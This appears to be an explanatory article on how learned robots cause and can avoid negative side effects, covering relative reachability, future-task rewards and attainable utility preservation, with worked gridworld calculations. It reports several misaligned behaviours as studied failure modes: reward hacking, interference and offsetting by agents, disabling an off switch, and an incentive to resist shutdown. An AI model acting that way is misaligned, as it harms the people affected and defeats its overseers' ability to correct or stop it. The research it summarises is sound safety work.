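# How learned robots can foresee and avoid negative side effects

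## What negative side effects are and why learned robots cause them

A negative side effect is an unwanted change that a robot causes while pursuing an objective that does not take that change into account. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives an example that later papers often reuse. A cleaning robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. The robot is not malfunctioning when it does this, because its reward does not take the vase into account.

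Amodei and colleagues trace negative side effects to objectives that cover only one aspect of a large environment. Such an objective implicitly gives every other aspect a weight of zero, so a robot that optimises it may cause major disruption for even a tiny gain on the task. They distinguish this from reward hacking, in which a system collects its reward without doing what the designer meant. For instance, a robot rewarded for an environment free of messes might disable its own vision so that it finds none, whereas the robot that knocks over the vase still delivers the box as intended.

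### States, actions, rewards and policies

Researchers usually describe such a robot with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of decisions made one step at a time. A *state* is the situation at one moment: where the robot, the box and the vase are. An *action* is what the robot does next, such as moving one step to the left. Each action leads, with some probability, to a new state, and brings a *reward*, which is simply a number. A *policy* is the rule, here usually a trained neural network, that maps what the robot observes to what it does next. Learning from rewards means searching for the policy π with the highest expected total,

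$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less when it lies below 1.

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a set of tiny simulated worlds in which an agent typically earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step, with no discounting. Under this scoring, suppose a robot can reach its goal in six steps by breaking the vase or in eight by going round it. The straight route earns 44 points and the detour earns 42. A robot that maximises reward would break the vase to gain two points, whatever the vase had cost, because the reward doesn't include that cost.

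For this reason Leike and colleagues keep a second score, the performance function, which is hidden from the agent and measures what the designers actually want. If that function deducts 10 points for a broken vase, the straight route's score falls to 34, below the detour's. A researcher can write this function down for a simulated world, but in a home it is only implicit in the behaviour people would like to see, and neither the designer nor the robot has access to it.

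### How robots learn policies

There are several ways to train a policy, and each can fail to account for the vase. In *reinforcement learning*, the robot tries actions, often in simulation, and an algorithm adjusts the network towards behaviour that earns more reward. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, that rewards computed from measured quantities don't protect conditions that aren't measured. For example, positions are enough to work out the distance to a cup, but not whether the cup is clean. *Imitation learning* needs no reward. A person demonstrates the task, and the network learns to reproduce the demonstrated action for each observation. The data record the demonstrator's care for the vase only as a movement, without the reason for it, and small errors can carry the robot into situations that no demonstration covers. *Vision-language-action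 models* build on networks already trained on images and text, and turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Such a model may well have learned that coffee ruins laptops, but Gao and colleagues stress that recognising an object and selecting a suitable action are separate requirements. The instruction "bring me the cup" also omits the laptop, just as the reward omitted the vase.

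### Seven properties of side effects

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2021), published in *AI Magazine*, gives the fullest classification of side effects, sorting them by seven properties. The examples below come from that article and include both real incidents and hypothetical ones.

| Property | Range | Example |
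|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | A self-driving car splashes pedestrians; a worse one fails to detect a construction worker's hand signals |
| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | New paint covers a mark on a wall; nobody can unbreak a vase |
| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | Every road to the destination has puddles |
| Frequency | Common or rare | A robot pushing a box dirties rugs, which happens often only where rugs cover most of the floor |
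| Stochasticity | Deterministic or probabilistic | A robot slips while pushing a box, and one slip in five scratches the wall |
| Observability | Full, partial or none | A robot observes the scratch it made but has no information that scratches are unwanted |
| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or does not | A robot vacuum runs over animal faeces and continues its cleaning cycle, smearing the mess around the house |

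Saisubramanian and colleagues conjecture that many side effects are moderately severe, bad enough to need attention but not bad enough to take the product out of service. They reason that developers generally test for catastrophes before release and overlook lesser harms. Nobody had counted cases to test this conjecture. Research at the time relied on toy problems, so the researchers also opened a public repository of real cases from news articles and scientific reports.

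Irreversibility is only a rough proxy for harm, although six of the ten methods in their review deal specifically with irreversible effects. Chopping an onion is irreversible even when someone wants it chopped, and a mark on the wall is a nuisance even though it can be painted over.

The designer's decision depends on whether the side effect can be avoided. If there is a dry road, the car can take it and lose a few minutes. If every road has puddles, someone has to decide how much the car should slow down to splash pedestrians less, though delay and splashing have no common unit. Saisubramanian and colleagues conclude that this balance requires feedback from users, because it depends on what they will tolerate.

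Observability involves two problems. The robot's sensors may not detect a side effect, in which case someone else has to report it, or they may detect it but nothing in the robot's model marks it as bad. Better cameras help only with the first problem.

### A side effect is not a task failure

A *task failure* means that the robot does not achieve the assigned task. It can occur without a side effect, and a side effect can occur without it. Suppose that a robot has to carry a cup of coffee across a desk on which a laptop lies open:

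| | No side effect | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Task achieved** | The cup arrives and the laptop stays dry | The cup arrives, but coffee spilled on the way ruins the laptop |
| **Task failed** | The gripper closes on air and the cup stays where it was | The robot drops the cup on the laptop |

The top right cell causes the most trouble in testing, because a log that records only whether the cup arrived counts the run that ruined the laptop as a success. Gao and colleagues state more generally that task success alone does not establish safety. *Position* (2026), a paper on models that score robot behaviour, describes the same pattern in tool use, where the robot appears to make progress while it puts objects in unstable places, makes unsafe contact with its surroundings or takes shortcuts. In the bottom left cell, a program that detects missed grasps will correctly raise an alarm even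 though nothing has been damaged. Anyone testing a robot therefore needs to count completed tasks and side effects separately.

The line between side effects and task failure can blur. Saisubramanian and colleagues give this example of a side effect caused by incomplete knowledge: self-driving cars in Boston stopped in front of seagulls standing in the street, until engineers added the knowledge that a car can edge forward and startle the birds. The cars seem to have damaged nothing, however, so "task failure" looks like the plainer description. Still, the case shows that the same gap in a robot's model can cause either problem.

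### Why a list of forbidden effects fails

Deducting points for breaking the vase works for that vase. Amodei and colleagues ask what happens when there are many kinds of "vase", such as an electrical socket the robot could short out or a wall it could damage. Leike and colleagues add scratched furniture and collisions with people, and say that listing such constraints explicitly is labour-intensive and brittle.

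Part of the difficulty is that a robot may lack prior knowledge of its side effects, for which Saisubramanian and colleagues give three reasons. First, designers find side effects hard to identify in advance. Second, robots end up in places unlike those where their makers trained and tested them. In South Korea, for example, a robot vacuum locked onto the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, a problem that surfaced only after the product reached Asia. Third, many side effects violate preferences, which differ between people and cultures and are hard to encode precisely.

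Even if a designer foresaw every side effect, each one on the list would still need a penalty and evidence the robot could use to detect the effect. A penalty that is too low doesn't change the robot's choice. In the calculation above, a penalty of 1 point for the vase leaves the straight route ahead by 43 to 42.

Lists are useful for some hazards. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that work beside people, relates the speed of brief contact with a human body to limits on force or pressure. This is possible because the hazard is known beforehand and the force can be measured. The same limits do not protect the laptop, because a cup can tip over without the arm touching anyone.

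Amodei and colleagues think a general approach to side effects is worth trying, even though each designer could be held responsible for handling them task by task, because side effects resemble one another across tasks more than the tasks themselves do. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. Amodei and colleagues also expect changes to be bad on average, since the existing state of a room may already reflect what people want. But penalizing a robot whenever the room differs from its starting state gives it a reason to resist changes that other people make, so a general method still needs to specify which changes count against the robot.

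### Where a designer can intervene

Designers can address side effects through the robot's objective, its path, or its actions during operation. This division roughly follows Gao and colleagues' distinction between safety in learning, planning and execution.

Designers can change the objective the robot learns to pursue. One way is to add a side-effect penalty, which reduces the reward in proportion to how much the robot has changed the world or its own options. Another is to set a budget. The designer assigns a cost to unwanted events and looks for the policy that maximises the expected reward $J_R$ while keeping the expected cost $J_C$ at or below a limit $d$. The limit holds on average over many runs, so a single run can still go badly wrong. Saisubramanian and colleagues also warn that redesigning the reward can degrade performance on the task or introduce new risks, so the robot needs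 thorough testing before it returns to work.

A robot can avoid some side effects by changing its path while keeping the same task. For example, an arm delivering a cup can swing wide of a laptop. The robot needs to know which objects to avoid and where they are, and its plan may no longer work if someone moves the laptop after the arm sets off.

The remaining option is to override the robot while it works, which requires a *monitor*, a program that checks whether harm or failure is coming. Some monitors check only present conditions, such as whether a sensor reading is out of date. To look ahead, a monitor can use a *world model*, a learned model that predicts the results of an action. Many world models first compress the robot's observations into a list of numbers, the *latent*, and then predict the next latent from the current one and the proposed action.

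A monitor by itself prevents nothing. A *safety filter* joins it to a controller that changes or replaces the actions it judges unsafe. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) breaks the filter into a monitor that outputs a safety margin, a backup policy such as braking, and a mechanism that decides when the backup policy applies. In the simplest version that mechanism is a switch:

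$$a = \begin{cases} a_{\text{task}} & \text{if the monitor accepts } a_{\text{task}} \\ a_{\text{backup}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This design is attractive because the filter can work without changing the policy's training, and the learned policy keeps control as long as its proposals pass.

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) gives two conditions for such a system to remain safe. The robot has to start in a state from which the backup policy can keep it safe, and the filter has to reject every task action that fails the monitor's check. Both conditions depend on how "safe" is defined, so the problem of listing what to avoid remains, though it is smaller. For example, a monitor that checks only the distance to people will let the coffee spill. Gao and colleagues point out that a robot within its permitted limits may already be moving too fast to stop before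 it crosses them.

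## Penalising lost possibilities: relative reachability in small simulated worlds

A robot that breaks a vase also rules out every later situation in which the vase is whole. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, turned this loss of possibilities into a general side-effect penalty, so that a designer would not have to list vases, sockets and walls one by one. They tested it at DeepMind on software agents that move one square at a time through small grids. At every step the agent receives

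$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $s_{t+1}$ is the resulting state. The penalty measures change against the *baseline* state $s'_{t+1}$. The *deviation measure* $d$ quantifies the difference between $s_{t+1}$ and $s'_{t+1}$, and $\beta$ is the number of points of task reward subtracted per unit of deviation.

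A penalty is more flexible than a ban, which matters because some tasks require irreversible actions. A rule that the agent must never make its starting state unreachable would forbid making an omelette, whatever the reward. With a penalty, the agent will still break eggs if the reward for the omelette is large enough, but it won't walk through a vase just to save a few steps.

### Three baselines

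Suppose a robot starts work at noon and moves a chair at 12:05. At 12:10 a person drinks a cup of coffee, and at 12:15 the robot pushes a box. Each baseline that Krakovna and colleagues compare describes a different room:

| | Chair | Coffee | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual room after the push | New place | Drunk | Pushed |
| *Starting state*: the room at noon | Old place | Not drunk | Not pushed |
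| *Inaction*: the room as it would now be if the robot had done nothing since noon | Old place | Drunk | Not pushed |
| *Stepwise inaction*: the room as it would now be if the robot had done nothing instead of its last action | New place | Drunk | Not pushed |

If the baseline is the starting state, the robot is penalised for the missing coffee, even though a person drank it. The inaction baseline removes that error but keeps penalising the robot for moving the chair for as long as the chair stays in its new place. The stepwise baseline penalises the robot only when it pushes the chair.

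### Relative reachability

To measure deviation, Krakovna and colleagues first define how easily an agent can get from a state $x$ to a state $y$:

$$R(x; y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of at most 1. If $\gamma_r = 1$, then $R$ is the probability of ever getting to $y$ under the best policy. If $\gamma_r = 0.99$, distance matters too, and a state ten steps away counts for about 0.90.

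The simplest deviation measure is *unreachability*, $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$, the difficulty of getting from the current state to the baseline. It reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is the same as for breaking one. If the task requires the agent to break one thing, the penalty then gives it no reason to avoid breaking others.

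*Relative reachability* looks at every state the agent might want to reach:

$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(R(b; x_i) - R(c; x_i),\, 0\big).$$

Here $c$ is the current state, $b$ is the baseline, and $x_1$ to $x_n$ are all the states of the world. For each state, the formula measures how much less reachable it is from the current state than from the baseline, counting any increase as zero. It then averages the results over all states. Krakovna and colleagues also test attainable utility, which compares the rewards an agent could still earn under various other reward functions.

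### A worked example

Take the robot from the earlier gridworld calculation, which earns 44 points by going straight through the vase and 42 by going round it. Divide the room into four areas and record whether the vase is whole or broken, which gives 4 × 2 = 8 states. While the vase is whole, the robot can reach all eight, since it can still break the vase. Afterwards it can reach only the four with a broken vase. With $\gamma_r = 1$,

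$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{8}\,(4 \times 1 + 4 \times 0) = 0.5.$$

If $\beta = 10$, the penalty is 5 points. The straight route now earns 39 points and the detour earns 42, so the robot goes around the vase.

This assumes the stepwise baseline, which penalises the robot only once for breaking the vase. Under either of the other baselines, the robot receives the penalty again at every step because the baseline state still contains a whole vase. If it breaks the vase on the third of six steps, it receives the penalty four times, for a total of 20 points. A value of $\beta$ that suits one baseline may therefore be quite wrong for another.

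With the stepwise baseline, the robot spares the vase only if $\beta$ is above 4, which makes the penalty larger than the two points saved by breaking it. A very high $\beta$ can stop the robot from making the delivery at all. If there is no way round the vase and the robot loses no points by standing still, then at $\beta = 10$ it breaks the vase and ends up with 39 points. At $\beta = 100$ breaking the vase would leave it with minus 6, so it stays where it is and the box never arrives. In choosing $\beta$, the designer judges whether the owner would accept a broken vase to get the delivery.

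The choice of which states to count is also a value judgement, though it looks like a technical detail. The vase, the routes and $\beta = 10$ are the same throughout the table below, and only the description of the room changes. The calculation assumes that the robot can rearrange flowers and sweep shards from place to place.

| What the description records besides the four areas | States | States lost | Penalty | Route chosen |
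|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the vase | 4 | 0 | 0 | Straight |
| Vase whole or broken | 8 | 4 | 5 | Detour |
| Vase whole (empty, with roses or with tulips) or broken | 16 | 12 | 7.5 | Detour |
| Vase whole, or broken with shards in one of five places | 24 | 4 | 1.67 | Straight |

The last description is more detailed than the second, but it makes the penalty for breaking the vase too small to prevent it, because it adds states that exist only once the vase is broken.

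Relative reachability is also less sensitive to the amount of damage than the comparison with a hundred vases suggests. In Krakovna and colleagues' example with two vases and four states, breaking one vase gives a deviation of 1/2. Breaking the second adds only 1/4, because half of the possibilities are already gone. In a larger room, breaking a third would add 1/8, which at $\beta = 10$ is a penalty of 1.25 points, less than the gain from saving two steps. The total deviation for a hundred vases stays below 1, less than twice the deviation for the first. People value the reachability of some states much more than others, so Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight, which a system could learn from human feedback. That would help, but people would again have to do part of the work of specifying what matters.

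The researchers tried eight values of $\beta$ from 0.1 to 300 in each world and kept the one that scored best on the hidden performance function. This shows that a suitable $\beta$ exists, but a designer who had such a function for a home would hardly need the penalty.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that the useful range of $\beta$ may be very narrow. A designer can start with a high $\beta$ and lower it until the agent does its job, but a single reduction can take the agent from doing nothing to doing damage. In some cases no value works. They give the example of a chemical plant that is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. The penalty is smaller for a reaction that releases a little mostly toxic waste than for one that releases a larger amount of something harmless. Raising $\beta$ eventually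 shuts the plant down without ever making the harmless reaction more attractive.

### What the agents did in three grid worlds

Krakovna and colleagues trained agents by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each state and updates it after every step. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes and stopped exploring in the last 1,000. The results are averages over 20 runs with different random seeds.

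- *Box* comes from Leike and colleagues. A box blocks the way to the goal. On the shortest path the agent pushes it down into a corner, where it is stuck for good, and on a slightly longer path the agent pushes it to the right. The hidden performance function deducts 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for one against a wall.
- *Sushi* has a conveyor belt carrying a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it at the end of the belt. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and needs the same number of steps whether or not it takes the dish off the belt on the way.
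- *Vase* has a similar belt, with a vase that breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off, and the episode runs for 20 steps.

The table gives the behaviour under the discounted measures ($\gamma_r = 0.99$), counting only decreases in reachability.

| Baseline | Deviation measure | Box | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability | Pushes it into the corner | Leaves the dish | Saves the vase |
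| Starting state | Relative reachability | Pushes it right | **Takes the dish** | Saves the vase |
| Inaction | Unreachability | Pushes it into the corner | Leaves the dish | **Puts the vase back** |
| Inaction | Relative reachability | Pushes it right | Leaves the dish | **Puts the vase back** |
| Stepwise inaction | Unreachability | Pushes it into the corner | Leaves the dish | Saves the vase |
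| Stepwise inaction | Relative reachability | Pushes it right | Leaves the dish | Saves the vase |

The corner shows why the penalty has to depend on how many states the agent can no longer reach. Even pushing the box to the right is irreversible in a narrow sense. The agent can push it back, but then stands on the other side of the box and cannot restore the exact starting position. Unreachability therefore gives both paths the maximum penalty, and the agent takes the shorter one. Relative reachability penalises the corner more, because the agent can no longer reach any state with the box elsewhere.

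Taking the dish is an example of *interference*, in which the agent prevents a change that it would not have caused. Once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains sushi, and a starting-state penalty counts that loss against it. The agent can avoid the penalty by taking away the person's meal. Unreachability passes this test only by accident, because the starting state becomes unreachable whatever the agent does. The penalty is therefore at its maximum in every case and cannot influence the choice. In a larger simulated world, *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a simple impact penalty also encouraged interference, giving agents an incentive to destroy newly generated patterns and so bring the world closer to its initial configuration.

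The inaction baseline prevents interference, since the person also eats the sushi in the world where the agent does nothing. But the vase also breaks in that world, so an agent that has rescued it keeps being penalised for the difference between a whole vase and a broken one. After collecting its 50 points, the agent can stop the penalties by putting the vase back on the belt, where it breaks. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*. Agents did not offset when the penalty used undiscounted relative reachability and counted only decreases in reachability. An agent with a whole vase can still break it, so the rescue makes nothing unreachable and incurs no penalty.

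The stepwise baseline avoids both errors. When the person eats the sushi, the dish disappears whether or not the agent has just acted. After the rescue, the vase stands beside the belt in the baseline too, so the agent has no reason to put it back. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind* (2025) later adopted the stepwise baseline for similar reasons.

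Krakovna and colleagues also tested the effect of ignoring gains in reachability. They used a world where the agent can disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before the agent reaches the goal. With the inaction baseline, agents penalised only for decreases in reachability disabled the switch, while agents penalised for any difference left it alone. But penalising every difference also discourages useful changes, and it produced offsetting in the Vase world under the inaction baseline, because a rescued vase counts as a difference. Krakovna and colleagues had no result for the stepwise baseline in the off-switch world because their implementation assumed a deterministic world, where each action has only one possible outcome.

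### Effects that arrive later

The stepwise baseline has its own flaw, because it can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later, a direct comparison of states never penalises the breakage. Just after the action the vase is still whole, and by the time it breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing at that moment.

To close this gap, Krakovna and colleagues use *inaction rollouts*. After each action they simulate two futures in which the agent does nothing more, one from the actual state and one from the baseline. They then replace the reachability of each state $x$ in the formula by its discounted average along the simulated future:

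$$RV_x(\tilde{s}_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R\big(\tilde{s}^{(t)}_{t+k};\, x\big).$$

Here $\tilde{s}_t$ is either the actual state or the baseline, and $\tilde{s}^{(t)}_{t+k}$ is the state $k$ steps into its rollout. If the agent could have rescued the vase until it broke, the loss begins at $k = 2$ and has a total weight of $\gamma^2$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the 5-point penalty of the worked example becomes 4.9, and the agent receives it when it puts the vase on the belt.

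Rollouts have a weakness, however. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a trip to a shop. A robot has to open the front door to leave the house, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. When the robot opens the door, the rollout simulates it doing nothing afterwards and predicts a broken vase, so the robot receives a penalty. One step later, doing nothing already means an open door and a broken vase, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. Closing the door would not remove the earlier penalty, so the robot gains nothing by closing it.

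Closing the door is also offsetting, but it is useful. Lindner and colleagues distinguish the two cases by how they relate to the task. The robot opened the door only to get to the shop, so it should undo the effects of opening it, whereas it took the vase off the belt to keep the vase whole, so it should not undo that. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to offset in both cases, and the inaction baseline can create it in both.

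The 2020 paper returns to the inaction baseline that runs from the start of the episode, and relies on the task reward to prevent harmful offsetting. For example, the designer can reward the agent in every state where the vase is whole, so that putting it back on the belt loses reward. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. First, a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore side effects. Second, many tasks have no distinct final state to reward. Third, an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its task has a reason to resist being switched off.

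### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

The 2020 method starts from the reason why side effects matter to people, which is that they may want something else done in the same room later. A robot that breaks the vase can no longer put flowers in it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add a reward for every task that the agent could still complete:

$$r_{\text{aux}} = \beta\, D \sum_i F(i)\; \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i}\right].$$

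Future task $i$ is to reach a goal state $g_i$, and $F(i)$ is the probability that it will be the next task. Because there is no information about what people will want, the paper gives every state the same probability. $N_i$ is the number of steps that the best policy needs to get from the current state to $g_i$. It is infinite for a task that has become impossible, so that task contributes nothing. The factor $D$ equals 1 when the current task has ended. Before that, it equals $1-\gamma$, the chance at each step that the current task stops and the next one begins.

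On its own, this reward leads to interference, because an agent can preserve future tasks by stopping people from using things up. The paper shows how strong this incentive is in a world with two states. By default, the world moves irreversibly from $x_0$ to $x_1$, but the agent can hold it in $x_0$, from which both states remain reachable. The agent earns more by doing this whenever $F(0) > (1-\gamma)F(1)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it interferes unless people are at least a hundred times as likely to want $x_1$ as $x_0$.

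The remedy is a *baseline policy*, a default course of action such as doing nothing. At each step, the method works out the state that this policy would have reached by now from the start. It then imagines two agents heading for the goal of each future task, one from the real state and a reference agent from the default state. The real agent gets credit only when both have arrived, so the last factor in the formula now depends on the slower of the two:

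$$\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(N_i,\, N'_i)}\right],$$

where $N'_i$ is the number of steps that the reference agent needs.

If the person would have eaten the sushi by default, the reference agent can never complete a task that needs sushi. The real agent then gets no credit for such a task even if it has saved the sushi, so it has no reason to take the sushi from the person.

Krakovna and colleagues prove that this removes interference in deterministic worlds. By their definition, an interference incentive exists if some policy can earn more than the baseline policy when there is no task reward. The reward for task $i$ depends on the larger of two travel times, which is never shorter than the reference agent's time, $N'_i$. Because $\gamma$ is below 1, the reward can never exceed $\gamma^{N'_i}$. An agent that follows the baseline policy receives this maximum, because its state is the same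 as the reference state. This holds for every task and every step, so no other policy can earn more in total. In deterministic worlds, the method also creates the same incentives as discounted relative reachability measured against the inaction baseline.

The proof does not extend to worlds with random events. Suppose a person walks into the room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere with the person in those cases, and in the other 90% it should avoid breaking the vase. An average over possible futures does not distinguish the two cases. The agent would have to know which one was about to happen, and the paper leaves open how to give it that information outside a simulator.

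### The future-task experiments

The new experiments used the Sushi and Box worlds, a different Vase world in which the vase stands on the shortest path, and two versions of the puzzle game Sokoban. In the Sokoban worlds, the agent collects two or three coins among an equal number of boxes, and can save time by pushing boxes where it cannot retrieve them. For comparison, some agents received a *reversibility* reward for being able to return to the starting state. The numbers are averages per episode.

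| Added reward | Sushi: interference | Vase: side effects | Box: side effects | Sokoban, 2 boxes: side effects | Sokoban, 3 boxes: side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact, no baseline policy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, exact, with baseline policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, network, no baseline policy | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
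| Future tasks, network, with baseline policy | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reversibility reward works only where the agent can finish its task without doing anything irreversible. In Sokoban, coins disappear when the agent collects them, so it loses the whole reward with the first coin and has no further reason to be careful with the boxes. Future tasks that involve moving boxes remain possible after the coins have gone, so the exact future-task agents go round the boxes.

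In the last two rows, a small neural network replaces the exact calculation. It takes a current state and a goal state and estimates the value of getting from one to the other. This version could scale, but its results are weaker. In the Vase world, 12% of the side effects remain, relative to an agent with no added reward. The share rises to 22% for Box, about 27% for Sokoban with two boxes and 35% with three. All of these worlds are tiny, so the trend is discouraging for using the method somewhere as complex as a kitchen.

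The 2020 paper also chose $\beta$ differently, taking the highest value at which the agent still earned the full task reward, or at least 90% of it for the network version. A designer can apply this rule without a hidden performance function, which makes it more practical than the 2018 search. However, if every way of completing the task does damage, the rule lowers $\beta$ until the agent completes the task anyway.

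### What a physical robot lacks

Relative reachability needs a known action that counts as doing nothing. In a grid world, the agent can stay on its square, but Lindner and colleagues note that for a car on a highway, doing nothing probably means a crash. Krakovna and colleagues described in 2018 how this affects a stepwise penalty. If a car on a winding road would crash by default at any moment, it gets no penalty for spilling coffee, because the coffee would spill in the crash too. Following the road would be a better default, but then someone has to define a safe default for every task. A robot arm holding a full cup has the same problem, since cutting the power would drop the cup and holding still might leave the arm in somebody's way.

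The 2018 experiments used a perfect model of what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The 2020 agents estimated this from experience. In any state where they had never tried doing nothing, they assumed that doing nothing would leave the world unchanged. That worked in the grids, but people and moving objects would soon make the assumption false.

More data would not entirely solve this. In *WhatIf*, Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026) prove that records of what a robot did cannot settle what another action would have done in the same situation. Suppose a glass falls half the time, whether a robot pushes it from the left or the right. The same glasses might fall either way, or each push might topple exactly the glasses that the other would have spared. The records look identical in both cases, because the robot can push each glass only once. Under suitable conditions, the records show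 the average effect of switching actions, but not how often a switch causes harm. Yang and colleagues propose a model that infers properties such as mass and friction from one outcome and reuses them to predict the alternative. They describe simulator experiments to test it but report no results.

Even a perfect model can cause problems where small movements have large consequences. Lindner and colleagues argue that almost any action then leads to a world very different from the baseline, so the agent either stops acting or needs a $\beta$ too low to prevent real damage. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two specific futures, but had not seen this implemented.

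Exact relative reachability requires a value for every pair of states. A table with 20 objects, each in one of 100 positions, has $10^{40}$ states, not counting the robot's joints. Krakovna and colleagues suggested estimating reachability with a set of representative states, though the worked example shows how much can depend on which states the designer picks.

Other researchers have tried to learn reversibility from experience. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) proposed learning a directional measure of reachability and using it to penalise an agent for transitions it could not undo. Some detectors learn to tell whether a pair of observations is in its original order, on the assumption that irreversible events look wrong when played backwards. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, identify a blind spot in these detectors. An object lying on the floor beyond the robot's reach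 looks the same forwards and backwards, as does an object resting safely on the table.

Their own benchmark checks recoverability by saving the complete state of a simulator, searching for a way back, and then restoring the saved state. Nobody can save and restore a real room this way. The grid-world agents also relied on resets during training, because the simulator repaired the vase after every episode. Shaik and Venkataraman tested training without such resets on a simulated arm that moves objects on a table. As they moved the targets closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended in an unrecoverable state rose from 10% to 95%, while it stayed at zero for arms trained with resets.

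## Penalising changes in what an agent could achieve: SafeLife

Like relative reachability, *attainable utility preservation* protects what an agent could do later, but it tracks only a few goals instead of every pair of states. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) start from the fact that designers correct a robot after it makes mistakes. If an error in its reward sends a factory robot to the wrong place, they can fix the reward, but if the robot breaks expensive equipment on the way, the fix comes too late because the robot can no longer do the work they wanted.

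The robot should therefore stay able to earn the correct reward, even though nobody has written that reward down. Turner and colleagues argue that this is possible because goals overlap. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and a broken machine disrupts production of everything made on it. An agent that stays able to pursue a handful of arbitrary goals will often stay able to pursue the correct one too.

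### The penalty

The designer supplies $n$ *auxiliary rewards*, which the agent doesn't have to pursue. They serve only to measure how much an action changes what the agent could achieve. In the version used by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, the agent receives

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

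Here $R(s,a)$ is the task reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty, as $\beta$ did for relative reachability. $Q_i(s,a)$ is an *action value*, the discounted total of auxiliary reward $i$ that the agent could earn by taking action $a$ now and then acting to maximise that reward. The penalty is the average change in these values compared with doing nothing for one step.

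Take again the robot that earns 44 points by going straight through the vase and 42 by going round it. Suppose that it has three auxiliary rewards, with these invented action values just before it reaches the vase:

| Auxiliary reward for | Value if it does nothing | Value if it breaks the vase | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers standing in the vase | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Being near the window | 6 | 7 | 1 |
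| Shards in the bin | 3 | 6 | 3 |

The average change is $(8+1+3)/3 = 4$, so with $\lambda = 1$ the penalty for breaking the vase is 4 points. Suppose each ordinary step changes only the window value, by 1, which gives a penalty of 1/3. The straight route consists of five ordinary steps and the breakage, so its penalty is 5.67 points and the robot earns 38.33 overall. The detour consists of eight ordinary steps, so its penalty is 2.67 points and the robot earns 39.33. The robot therefore takes the detour. If $\lambda$ were below 2/3, it would break the vase.

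In the 2019 version, Turner and colleagues divided the total change by the total the agent could earn after doing nothing, which here gives 12/17, or about 0.71. This makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards and makes it easy to see when $\lambda$ is too high. In their grid worlds, reaching the goal earned the agent 1 point, ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary value to zero. The penalty for finishing was therefore exactly $\lambda$, so the agent never finished when $\lambda$ was above 1.

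The penalty is small for actions that the agent can easily undo. For auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1 per step, Turner and colleagues prove a limit on how much any auxiliary value can differ between two states. With $\gamma = 0.97$, their setting for SafeLife, the limit is 1 if the agent can get from either state to the other in one step, about 8.8 if it needs ten steps, and about 33 if the change is irreversible.

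### Why gains in ability count

The third row of the table adds to the penalty although breaking the vase makes the robot *better* at collecting shards. Turner and colleagues count gains, even though a more capable robot could also earn more of the correct reward, because designers need to be able to switch the robot off. A penalty on losses alone would leave the robot free to disable the switch, as in Krakovna and colleagues' off-switch world.

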